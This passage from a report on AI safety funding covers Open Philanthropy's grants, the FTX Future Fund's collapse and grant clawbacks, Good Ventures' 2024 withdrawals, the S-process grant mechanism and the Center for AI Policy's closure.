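MIRI's four grants totalled $14.6 million, less than half of what OpenAI received in one grant. That grant also gave Karnofsky a seat on the board of OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit laboratory. Georgetown's centre, which advises the American government on security and technology, received more than MIRI and OpenAI combined.

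MIRI came to depend on Open Philanthropy. The first grant was about a quarter of MIRI's budget, and from 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half. MIRI (2020) expected $4.38 million a year from it, roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budget for 2020 and 2021. Part of the 2020 grant was to come from a new partner, Ben Delo, who had co-founded a cryptocurrency exchange. MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) corrects this, stating that Open Philanthropy had dropped the partnership and found the money elsewhere.

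### Money or deep learning?

By the early 2020s the experimental strand was far larger than the theoretical one. The biggest funder had studied both and gave most of its research money to machine learning, but the timing weakens the case that grants caused the difference. Deep learning had been gaining ground since the early 2010s, before any of these grants, and Musk's competition, the first large one, funded rather little of it.

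MIRI also began changing its research before Open Philanthropy had given it anything. In May 2016, two months after the deep-learning program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, MIRI announced a second research programme, on machine learning. It may also have had a possible grant in mind, since it had been talking to these funders for years. Open Philanthropy then encouraged the change by listing impressive results from the new programme among the possible reasons to renew its support. But when Open Philanthropy greatly increased that support in 2017, it was rewarding MIRI's work on logical induction, which was pure theory. If MIRI had been changing its research to please its funder, it would have learned from this that it didn't need to.

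The theorists weren't short of money either. If $4.38 million was 60% of MIRI's predicted budget, the whole predicted budget was about $7.3 million a year, more than three times its budget at the time of the harsh review. The decision to turn down the $1.5 million a year probably delayed MIRI's growth by about a year, because the grant that followed was worth $1.25 million a year. Four to six researchers would have been a large addition to such a small group, and some of them may have gone into other work for good. Still, a year's delay seems unlikely to have determined which strand would lead.

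Deep learning brought the experimental strand resources that no foundation could have supplied. OpenAI raised about $137 million in donations in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), OpenAI later spent over $100 million on training a single model. It had adopted a profit-making structure in 2019 to raise money on that scale from investors. AI companies now had their own reasons to employ people who could make deep-learning systems behave as intended, and much less use for theorems about idealised agents.

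The two explanations also overlap. Open Philanthropy favoured machine learning largely because its advisers expected deep learning to matter, so the technology had part of its effect through the grants. The fellowships and the Berkeley centre probably made AI safety respectable in universities a few years sooner. The funder deserves more of the credit for the policy centres. Progress in AI gave Washington a reason to want advice about it, but Georgetown's centre opened with Open Philanthropy's money.

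Resource dependence theory predicts that a group getting 60% of its budget from a funder critical of it would conform to that funder's wishes. MIRI mostly didn't, perhaps because the funder gave it general support and wanted it to differ from other groups. The complaints about manners and academic standing resemble the older foundations' preference for respectable professionals, but here the funder became the unconventional group's largest donor.

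### The Future Fund

In February 2022 a second very large funder appeared, the FTX Future Fund. Its backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had decided as a student to make as much money as he could and give it away. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and said it could go up to $1 billion. It supported AI safety, pandemic prevention and other "longtermist" work, which aims to improve humanity's prospects over the very long run.

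The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) names three major contributors besides Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All three were his colleagues at FTX or its sister trading firm, so the four donors' fortunes depended on the same business. The fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had led Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI. A second funder therefore brought less variety of judgement to the field than one might expect.

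The way it gave money away was new, however. The FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) describes giving 21 part-time grantmakers budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, on the theory that large funders often don't hear about the best opportunities. Within weeks the fund had more than 100 of these regrantors. Each could recommend grants, which the fund's staff checked for conflicts of interest and possible harm and usually approved within 72 hours. The fund also held an open competition, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks.

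By the middle of 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million:

| Who chose the project | Grants | Total (millions) | For AI (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 | $11 |
| Staff, from the open competition | 69 | $27 | $5 |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 | $5 |

The regrantors made nearly two thirds of the grants with less than a quarter of the money. They mattered most in AI safety, where they made 60 of the 76 grants. A researcher who failed to interest one regrantor could try another, so the field must have seemed to have many funders. All the regrantors counted as one funder on the concentration index, because it was based on where the money originally came from.

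The grants that the staff chose themselves were much larger and more conventional. Fortune (2022) reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and $15 million for Longview, the adviser that later helped fund nuclear security. Beckstead and the philosopher Will MacAskill, who was also on the fund's team, advised Longview.

### Collapse and repayment

In early November 2022, FTX ran out of money to return to its customers. The Future Fund's whole team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions" about the business that had funded them. Fortune quoted their warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried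 of fraud.

Grantees who had already received their money could also have to return it. American bankruptcy law can allow a failed company's managers to recover payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing, so that creditors get a fairer share. FTX's new managers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. By early 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court.

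Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, returned the largest publicly known sum. Its *EV updates* puts the settlement at $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. Effective Ventures announced at the same time that it would split its projects into independent organisations, because the episode had shown the drawbacks of keeping them together.

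Other groups resisted. In October 2023 FTX went to court to get records that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had refused to hand over (PYMNTS, *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*). The managers also sued the Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs offices and websites for AI safety researchers, over about $5 million. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* reports that the sum included a $1 million deposit on a Berkeley hotel. Lightcone's director, Oliver Habryka, denied that FTX money had helped buy the property. Lightcone also said it had spent almost all of its grants on the agreed work before the collapse.

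*The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained to grantees that the deadline for new claims had passed in November 2024. Until then, FTX's grantees had to look for new funding while wondering whether they would have to repay their FTX grants, and careful organisations had to consider keeping some of that money in reserve.

### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

Open Philanthropy was the one obvious place for most of the stranded projects to seek funding. It had no money in FTX, but it responded that November by pausing most new longtermist commitments, including those for AI safety, though it continued to honour existing commitments and make some urgent grants. It would now have to choose among many more applicants, and the number of people doing this work was growing. Its own capital had also fallen during the year, partly because of the drop in the shares of Meta, the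 company behind Facebook, which Good Ventures' co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had helped to start.

The pause ended around the turn of the year. To set a new standard, the staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months in tiers, along with some made by FTX's funders. They estimated how much they could spend each year without exhausting their capital too soon. Grants in the top four tiers would still qualify, and those in the fifth would under certain conditions. Open Philanthropy reported in January 2023 that about 40% of its recent longtermist spending would have passed the stricter test and 70% the looser one. It suggested 55% as a reasonable single figure.

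Open Philanthropy expected its total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, so this was not a 45% budget cut. The money would go to stronger applications, some of them from former FTX grantees. But a project just below the new line might lose its funding without having got any worse. If the field had had ten independent funders, the project could have applied to the other nine, who might have judged it differently.

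No public study has followed the 262 projects, so the pattern of losses has to be inferred from the grants. Promotion of effective altruism had the most money at stake, since it was the fund's largest category at $34 million, compared with $30 million for work on pandemics and other catastrophes and $20 million for AI. Groups in that category also had to repay large sums and try to raise more while newspapers were linking the movement to a fraud.

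Projects outside Open Philanthropy's interests may have been worse off, because it said it would consider only FTX grantees working in its focus areas. About $48 million of the fund's money had gone to other subjects, including a $15 million grant evidently made to Longview, which survived. The rest included work on economic growth, improving how institutions reason, and finding talented young people. Philosophy News' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* mentions university philosophers whose projects were also at risk.

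Within AI safety, individuals and new groups were probably the most exposed. They had relied on regrantors who knew them personally, and 110 of the regrantors' 168 grants were for less than $50,000. Open Philanthropy promised to avoid costly disruption for its "core grantees", which didn't include researchers halfway through a first small grant. MIRI's contributor lists show only $132,226 from Bankman-Fried's trading firm, so the oldest group in the field lost little directly.

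FTX failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its grantees, so its bankruptcy would have been a good test of what its money had achieved if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT less than three weeks later. Public interest in AI risk rose sharply in 2023 and brought in new researchers and donors. AI safety's growth that year doesn't prove that the Future Fund's grants had been unnecessary, because the field might have grown even faster with them.

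The choice of funders did change. For a few months, a longtermist project that Open Philanthropy had rejected could apply to another funder of similar ambition. After November 2022, it usually had to seek much smaller sums elsewhere. Open Philanthropy still depended mainly on Good Ventures, which in 2024 decided to stop funding several areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking.

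## Good Ventures' withdrawal from some lines of work, 2024 to 2025

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" through Open Philanthropy. According to Good Ventures, these made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would also stop expanding into new causes for the time being, but generally planned to give more in the areas it already funded. Unlike MacArthur in nuclear security, it was not leaving any field altogether.

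The foundation withdrew mainly because its leaders' attention was limited. It had added many causes in a couple of years, each of which took their time and energy, and it now wanted a smaller set of strategies that they felt more "bought in" to. It had already told the affected grantees, and it said the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It also admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, which it hoped other donors would take.

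Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, co-founded Open Philanthropy and normally relied on its staff to find and assess grants. This time Good Ventures itself made the decision, and it stated this openly.

### Which lines of work lost support

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the affected areas with the announcement. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, gave the one example of research on digital minds, a new area his staff had hoped to explore. Digital minds are AI systems that might be conscious or otherwise matter morally. The other entries below come from grantees, observers and Moskovitz's remarks in the online discussion of the announcement. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure compiled the longest list. Lightcone runs LessWrong,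 the main website of the rationalist community, which formed around the study of good reasoning and overlaps heavily with AI safety.

| Line of work | What the funder or its adviser said | What grantees and observers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | Berger: staff were interested, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it | Rethink Priorities, a research group, probably lost significant funding |
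| Farmed shrimp and insects | Moskovitz: not yet convinced that insects should take money from chickens, cows or pigs | Good Ventures left the area |
| Wild animals | Did not name it | Good Ventures left the area |
| Rationalist community projects | Moskovitz: did not want to be responsible for that community any more | Habryka: some organisations lost all their funding |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Berger, in October 2025: Good Ventures was now open to a wider range | Habryka: anything right-leaning was off limits |
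| Human genetic engineering | Did not name it | Habryka: off limits |

The entry on right-leaning work is the most disputed. When Habryka's claim spread, one person replied that it was false, and others pointed to grants for the Niskanen Center's work on immigration and for a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. The American Conservative Union grant dates from 2021, so it can't show what Good Ventures would fund after June 2024. Berger's later statement about "a wider range" implies some earlier restriction on AI policy, but not one as broad as Habryka believed.

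### A small cut for the funder

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directed over $1 billion in 2025, an increase of more than 50% from 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its 2024 total was therefore somewhere near $670 million, some of it from donors other than Good Ventures. Five per cent of that is about $33 million, so the lines of work that Good Ventures dropped probably received less than that a year in total.

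That can still be most of a small strand's income. Suppose a foundation gives away $600 million a year, including $3 million of the $4 million that supports research on some neglected subject. If it stops funding the subject, its own giving falls by 0.5 per cent, while the researchers lose three quarters of their money. The cut may not reduce spending on the wider cause. According to one reply to the announcement, the budget for farm animals would stay the same, and money from the abandoned strategies would go to other strategies within it. In that case, some of the money withdrawn from work on shrimp could have gone to work on chickens.

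Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures for much of its recent work on shrimp and insects. Within a few months of the withdrawal, the Navigation Fund, another philanthropic funder, committed to sustaining the insect work through 2026, though that work still depended on one main funder. Rethink Priorities' other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still had no secure funding. It had raised some money for work on digital minds, but had no long-term commitment.

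Work on digital minds did better later. By 2026 Longview had a fund for the subject, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, listed the welfare of AI systems among its priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's early donors. Its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* offered special rounds on animal welfare and on "human self-enhancement", which is close to the genetic work on Habryka's list.

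Tallinn also helped the rationalist groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,311,000 for Lightcone, $500,000 of it on condition that other donors gave too. Three projects hosted by Epistea, a Czech association, were due to get a total of $864,000. Most of that was for a research group, so it may not have replaced the funding that Habryka said Czech community-building work had lost. FABRIC, which runs the ESPR summer programme for talented students, was due to get $85,000, $75,000 of it conditional on matching gifts.

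Groups that already interested another rich donor seem to have had the best chance of finding money. Good Ventures had hoped that its exit would lead to a more diverse set of funders. That may have happened for work on digital minds, but there is little sign of it so far for work on wild animals.

### Reputation, attention and conviction

Habryka's main complaint was that Good Ventures had cut off organisations as well as subjects. He would have expected a group that did good work on AI safety and also ran rationalist events to lose only the money for the events. But he said several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed that a group working in a barred area could usually get no funding unless that work was a small fraction of what it did. He called the policy a blacklist and named Lightcone, ESPR and a similar programme, SPARC, as examples.

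Moskovitz did not really deny this. He said he had first tried to handle problems case by case, but could not predict well enough how a grant would turn out when he made it. "Broad strokes" were the practical alternative, he said, because he could not get to know every grantee and had disagreed with the results too often to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement by default. He no longer wanted to find out that he had paid to give someone he loathed a platform. He was probably referring to Manifest, a conference recently held at Lightcone's venue in Berkeley and criticised for attracting people with racist views.

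They disagreed more about the motive. Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna were worried about their reputation, and about "weird" projects that might cause them other problems. Moskovitz at first said this was basically right, then took it back because readers had reduced it to public relations. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources scarcer than money. His examples were anxiety about retribution for his national political work, and the effort of standing behind insect welfare when he wasn't convinced it was the best use of the money.

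Good Ventures' later giving supports his claim that money was not the scarce resource. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) describes commitments of $4.5 billion over three years to the global health programmes that GiveWell recommends. Giving a billion dollars on GiveWell's advice probably takes less of a donor's attention than making a few small grants that he has to defend to friends and journalists. Reputation still matters, because defending a grant takes attention, so the two explanations are closer than the argument between the two men suggests.

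Critics thought that if Good Ventures wanted to avoid bad publicity, it had withdrawn from the wrong areas. Most of the hostile coverage of effective altruism had been about FTX and the fear of human extinction from AI, and Good Ventures was still funding work on AI risk. Moskovitz still expected plenty of criticism but thought that funding fewer controversial projects would reduce it.

Habryka also argued that the strange ideas had drawn in other donors, such as Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin. Moskovitz's impression was that the movement had become less appealing to other funders, and he thought Habryka should treat Moskovitz's own departure as evidence of how attractive the ideas were. MIRI's history gives Habryka some support, since Thiel and Tallinn funded its unconventional work years before Open Philanthropy gave it anything, but it doesn't show how many other people the strange ideas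 kept away. An animal advocate in the same discussion argued more specifically that campaigns for chickens had existed before effective altruists arrived, while promising work such as stunning shrimp before slaughter got funding only because the movement had been willing to take odd ideas seriously.

### Guessing what the funder wants

Moskovitz, the donor, conceded that there was "empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", which is unusually direct evidence of self-censorship. He wrote that he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. He seems to have been speaking of Open Philanthropy's own staff, and he was relying on Habryka's account of how they felt. Habryka believed that the effect extended beyond the staff. He had heard from other organisations that Open Philanthropy had strongly hinted they might lose all their funding if they started work in certain areas.

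Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, gave a more ordinary example in 2026, saying he had sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Both men have an interest in the matter, as Habryka had lost a funder and Lewars runs his own fund. Still, someone would probably ask this question in any organisation that got most of its money from one funder.

The lack of a published list probably made the problem worse, because grantees who have to guess what a funder won't support may also avoid similar work that it would still fund. Moskovitz said little because he felt that each detail gave people, including some within effective altruism, something else to attack. However, saying little also left other donors unsure which gaps they needed to fill.

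Resource dependence theory would predict most of this. Moskovitz came close to stating the theory himself when he said his apparent power came from the lack of other funders, not from formal control. He offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board and said he had not wanted to dominate the field. But self-censorship among dependent grantees also varies with how much disagreement they think their funder will accept, as MIRI's independence showed.

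### The partial reversal

In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a few smaller areas, such as broad research on humanity's long-term future. He did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationalist community.

Berger didn't think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and could direct promising projects to them. The change may have mattered more to grantees than to Open Philanthropy. A group working on digital minds had spent more than a year looking for money elsewhere, and now had to decide how far to rely on a funder that had changed its mind once. The reversal also suggests, as the foundation had said, that the original cut was not a settled judgement about the merits of these subjects.

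When he announced the exits, Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder "a structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophes. AI safety still relied heavily on one funder in 2025. By rough public figures, Coefficient directed about $400 million, compared with $60 million from Longview, $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $30 million from Macroscopic and smaller sums from others. On the concentration index, this is equivalent to about 1.8 funders of equal size. The figures are partly guesses and may count some money twice, but Coefficient's lead is too large for these errors to matter much.

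### How the S-process works

Giving more people a say in where the money goes can reduce this dependence. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this with the S-process, short for "simulation process". Software combines the views of several grant evaluators, known as recommenders, without requiring them to agree.

Suppose a donor has $200,000 to give and two recommenders, Ana and Ben. A shrimp-welfare group, a policy institute and a mathematician have applied.

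1. Each recommender estimates how much good each extra dollar would do for each applicant. The first dollars usually do the most. Ana would give the shrimp group $60,000 and then the institute up to $80,000. Ben thinks the shrimp group is a waste of money. He would give the institute up to $80,000 and then the mathematician up to $60,000.
2. The donor makes similar estimates for the recommenders. She trusts Ana and Ben equally, so each has $100,000 to allocate.
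3. The software divides the cost of any project that both of them want to support. Since their budgets are equal, each pays $40,000 towards the institute. Ana's other $60,000 goes to the shrimp group and Ben's goes to the mathematician.
4. Everyone looks at the simulated result, argues about it and revises their estimates. The donor can then adjust the final amounts.

All three applicants get what they need. If Ana and Ben had formed a committee and had to agree on every grant, only the institute would have received funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over those that everyone finds acceptable.

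But the donor still makes the final decision. If she loses faith in Ana and lets Ben allocate the whole $200,000, the shrimp group gets nothing, even though nobody has learned anything new about shrimp.

The 2025 round shows both effects. Twelve recommenders, divided into three panels, recommended $34.33 million. MIRI was due to receive $1,607,000, including $1,561,000 from the three recommenders on the "Freedom" panel. The six on the main panel, who included MIRI's own president, contributed only $46,000, and the "Fairness" panel contributed nothing. The others may have held back because a recommender has less reason to support a group whose needs someone else is already meeting, rather than because they disliked MIRI. Even so, an organisation that depends on the enthusiasm of a few people does much better under this system than it would with a committee.

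The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the Freedom panel to allocate $2 million to $4 million, but the panel allocated $13.99 million. The Fairness panel allocated $1.8 million, a little less than expected. These differences were probably due in part to Tallinn's estimates of how far to trust each recommender, which help determine how much each one can give away.

Tallinn was also the only funder in 2025, when he had twelve recommenders. In the 2021 round, six recommenders had advised three funders. Three of the six recommenders named in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* returned in 2025. The fund estimates that its 2026 rounds will distribute $20 million to $40 million, again funded by Tallinn and guided by his priorities.

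To bring in new money, the 2025 round included nearly $10 million in recommended matching pledges, which a group can collect only if other donors also give. About $1.4 million of MIRI's money was a matching pledge. Such pledges give other donors a reason to contribute, though some would have given anyway.

### Lightcone Commons and other attempts

In 2026 Habryka opened the S-process to any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. According to *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), funders can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own or choose projects directly. They can see almost all the evaluations before committing money, and nobody can veto another funder's grant. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and Lightcone takes another 3%.

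The tentative list of first-round funders included Moskovitz, with about $5 million and possibly $10 million over the first year. He planned to give through a platform built by Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, which he had stopped funding two years earlier. At the full rate, Lightcone's fee on his $5 million would be $150,000. The arrangement suits what he had said he wanted, since he can choose which grants his money funds and leave the others to people who believe in them.

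Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other funders gave another $10 million. The listed sums total about $24 million and give an index of 0.25, the same as four equal funders would. This is much less concentrated than Tallinn's own rounds, but it counts the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund as independent, although they have the same head. Tallinn and Moskovitz together account for about 60% of the money. The first evaluators included Nate Soares and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, both recommenders in Tallinn's 2025 round. Lightcone Commons has since announced that it has settled the first round's grants.

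Manifund, founded in 2023, gives individual regrantors budgets and publishes everything, including applications. It can approve a grant within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. That speed helps people starting a first project, as it did under the FTX Future Fund, but a group with 20 employees would have to get most of its budget elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 partly to show that it now worked for several donors. It has 13 funds that pool money from different people, according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving reports that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025. These other donors could protect a grantee if Good Ventures lost interest, provided that they wanted to keep funding it.

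Habryka doubted it would work for the lines of work Good Ventures had dropped. He expected Open Philanthropy's staff to keep considering Moskovitz's reputation even when advising someone else, and thought a new donor with more than about $200 million should hire some of them away and start a separate organisation. Another participant thought he was too pessimistic, because many think tanks had started with one funder and gradually built their own reputations. Moskovitz said he already worked alongside other donors without, as far as he knew, getting in their way.

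Coefficient is also funding new grantmakers that would partly compete with it. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers new funds between $200,000 and more than $50 million each, and Coefficient hopes each will go on to distribute at least $100 million from other donors. The offer covers global health and wellbeing, where Coefficient is far from the only large funder, but not AI safety.

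Lewars wanted to go further, and would rather have seen a second organisation of Coefficient's size than have Coefficient double. He wanted newly rich donors, particularly from AI companies, to build other large grantmakers instead of giving their money to Coefficient, though he did not want to break up Coefficient or shrink it. An applicant rejected by one grantmaker could then apply to another, and a scandal at one would not endanger the whole field.

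He also set out the objections. New organisations might poach Coefficient's experienced staff, make worse grants at first and sometimes accidentally fund the same project twice. More seriously, when any funder can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether a project goes ahead. If five funders each have a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting an unusual but good project, all five will reject it only about 8% of the time. But if each has a 10% chance of wrongly backing a harmful one, at least one will back it about 41% of the time. Lewars replied that having a small number of large funders who compare notes would limit this danger, and that a single funder can make harmful grants too.

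### Many judges, few donors

Those percentages assume that the judges make mistakes independently. Five recommenders chosen by one donor, partly because he respects their thinking, are less likely to err independently than five separate foundations. They may still disagree a great deal, as MIRI's funding shows, so extra recommenders give an unusual project more chances even if all the money is Tallinn's.

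Letting many people decide how to spend one donor's money does not protect anyone against a change in the donor. The Future Fund's regrantors all lost their budgets in the same week. Open Philanthropy also employed many people with different views of what was worth funding, and Good Ventures overruled them in 2024. Berger agreed with Habryka that staff would no longer be able to recommend a non-trivial part of what they considered most valuable, though he was not sure the change was huge.

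Separate donors can be less independent than they look. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. If so, a crash in AI shares could reduce both men's giving at once, and a field that both fund would be less safe than its index suggests.

This question had already come up between Habryka and Open Philanthropy. He said that its staff had discouraged him for years from building systems for other donors, and had declined to support Lightspeed Grants, an earlier version of the idea. Someone objected that Open Philanthropy's money would only have turned Lightspeed into another regranting programme. Habryka replied that he had wanted the money for software and running costs, to make giving easier for new donors. The objection had some merit, because Tallinn was the largest funder of both Lightspeed's round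 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own, according to the Fund, so Lightspeed had not yet made the field much less dependent on him. But donors who find giving difficult may never start, and the more varied list of donors to Lightcone Commons suggests that the software was worth building. Moskovitz said he regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility.

A donor could give up control more completely by endowing an independent grantmaker with a large sum that he could never take back. Its grantees would be safe from any later change in his views. Moskovitz had once proposed something like this, but his team told him critics would hold him responsible for whatever the new body funded, and he came to agree. In San Francisco, people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed Boudin. The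 grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. Habryka accepted that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation but thought it would still have made the field's funding more diverse. Moskovitz said he might return to the idea in some years if other ways of bringing in more funders failed.

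## AI policy research, ambitious legislation and the campaign for a pause

Good Ventures stopped funding some subjects in 2024 but kept funding AI policy, where people have argued about which kind of work deserves the money. Nearly everyone in the field wants governments to make AI companies more careful. Researchers at places like the Georgetown centre study what the rules could be. Moderate advocates lobby for measures that Congress might pass soon, while others lobby for much stricter laws or march for a halt to the most advanced AI. In 2025 a group that wanted a strict law ran out of money, and its staff partly blamed funders' preference for research.

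### A strict law for Congress

The Center for AI Policy began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It was a 501(c)(4), so it could lobby without limit. Its model bill, the Responsible AI Act, amounted to a licensing system for the most advanced AI. Developers would have had to let independent auditors check each new system for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A small government office would have reviewed the audit and could have blocked release if it wasn't satisfied. The bill would also have made companies liable for disasters, required large data centres to identify their customers, and let the government act immediately if an AI system was escaping human control.

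Jason Green-Lowe, the Center's executive director, counted 406 meetings with congressional staff in under two years, held by a team that averaged about six people. He wrote that the Center met most of the staff responsible for AI policy about once a quarter. Even if all 406 meetings had taken place in one year, they would have allowed quarterly meetings with only about 100 people. Congress has 535 voting members, so his statement can't be right if he meant every office, though 100 well-chosen people might be enough to get a bill written.

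The results are hard to judge. Green-Lowe says that three senior offices accepted the Center's changes to their draft bills, for example to give a safety office more power. He did not name the offices, because that would break Washington's rules of discretion, and none of the bills passed in an unusually unproductive Congress. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a smaller example that is easier to check, would have provided $5 million to work out how laboratories that sell synthetic DNA should vet their customers. According to Green-Lowe, the Center was the only organisation listed as endorsing it, although the bill was fairly uncontroversial and many people in AI safety worry about engineered diseases.

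The Center did not ask for a pause in AI development. Congressional aides gave its staff blank stares and soon ended the meeting when they mentioned a ban or pause on superintelligence research, but invited them back when they talked about compulsory audits. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better, but saw nothing the Center could do to bring one about. The Center therefore softened its demand to suit legislators. There is no sign that a funder asked it to, though a list of grants could easily make the change look like channeling.

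In 2025 Green-Lowe announced that the Center would close unless it found money within 30 days, and it did close. Tristan Williams, a research fellow there, said that donors had eagerly given six-figure sums in 2024 but that rejection was widespread in 2025.

Green-Lowe's best argument for keeping it open was that the AI safety movement should have a bill, and someone in Washington to promote it, ready for the next time Congress became alarmed. The movement had neither in spring 2023, when prominent warnings caused such alarm. Krepon made much the same case for nuclear experts, who were useful when the Soviet Union broke up because they had already done the work. A funder that asks each year which laws have passed will undervalue this kind of preparation and will find it hard to tell a group that is preparing well from one that is achieving nothing.

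### How many researchers for each advocate

Green-Lowe followed his appeal with a series of essays arguing that AI safety funders generally favour research over advocacy. He counted the full-time staff working on American AI governance and found about three researchers for every advocate. He thought the ratio should be reversed, because the field already had a dozen or so good proposals that nobody had turned into bills or lobbied for.

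The count depends on who is classed as a researcher. Analysts at Georgetown's centre or at RAND, a large policy research organisation, also talk to officials, which could reasonably be called advocacy in some cases. Williams, who agreed with Green-Lowe, thought three to one was too low and guessed five to one. A headcount can't show what the right ratio would be. Advocates need policies to propose, and one good lobbyist might use the work of several researchers.

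Williams looked through the grants that AI safety funders had published and found that less than 2% of the money went to direct advocacy, meaning the kind of lobbying a 501(c)(4) does. The true share was probably higher, because individual donors don't publish their gifts and some funders say they may leave political grants off their lists. Someone who knew the field suggested 2.5%, and Williams settled on "less than 3%". He also guessed that AI safety received about $800 million a year, which would mean about $20 million for direct advocacy. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to Georgetown's centre was $55 million.

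The $20 million figure is very uncertain. Williams was 90% confident that the share lay between 1% and 15%, and he put the total between $400 million and $2 billion. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a range of $4 million to $300 million.

The estimates also measure different things, as they did for grassroots climate groups:

| What counts as advocacy | Out of what | Share |
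|---|---|---|
| Advocates, by Green-Lowe's count | Staff in American AI governance | 25% |
| Advocates, by Williams's guess | The same staff | 17% |
| Advocates, by Williams's guess | All AI safety staff, including technical researchers | 7% |
| Direct lobbying | Published AI safety grants | Under 2% |
| Direct lobbying | All AI safety money | About 2.5% |
| Advocacy in a broader sense | All AI safety money | 5% to 15% |

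Advocacy's share of under 3% looks much worse than the three-to-one staff ratio mainly because most of the total pays for technical research. A funder could give advocates half of its policy budget and still give them a small share of the whole. The staff counts are therefore a better guide to whether funders neglect advocacy within AI policy, although they don't measure salaries or expenses. Some of the gap comes from tax rules that make it harder for foundations and charities to support lobbying.

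Green-Lowe thought the grantmakers' backgrounds were the cause. He classified the staff of AI safety funders and found four with academic backgrounds for every one with political advocacy experience. He then read the LinkedIn profiles and official biographies of the people handling AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. As far as he could tell, none had made grants at a traditional foundation. One had been a fundraiser for a decade, and a few others had worked at ordinary charities.

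People leave things out of their profiles, and the teams are small enough that a few hires could change the ratio. Williams noted that funders, especially Longview, had recently been recruiting people with policy experience. The census also left out people who work on other causes, such as Carl Robichaud, who ran Carnegie's nuclear grants before joining Longview. More importantly, a grantmaker's background is only indirect evidence of bias. A funder that had decided research was more useful would naturally hire researchers to assess it.

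Green-Lowe proposed that funders publish written criteria and assign points to each. He had spent five years running competitions for homelessness grants, in which a housing project could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He complained that he still did not know how many bills Open Philanthropy thought the Center should have been able to edit for $2 million. That is a fair complaint from someone who has lost his funding. But Williams listed funders' preference for immediate, concrete results among the biases against advocacy. Climate foundations that planned in tonnes of carbon had trouble seeing the value of a new local chapter. A points system could easily make this bias worse, and although advocates might learn from it why an application failed, the application might be no more likely to succeed.

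### Reasons for turning the Center down

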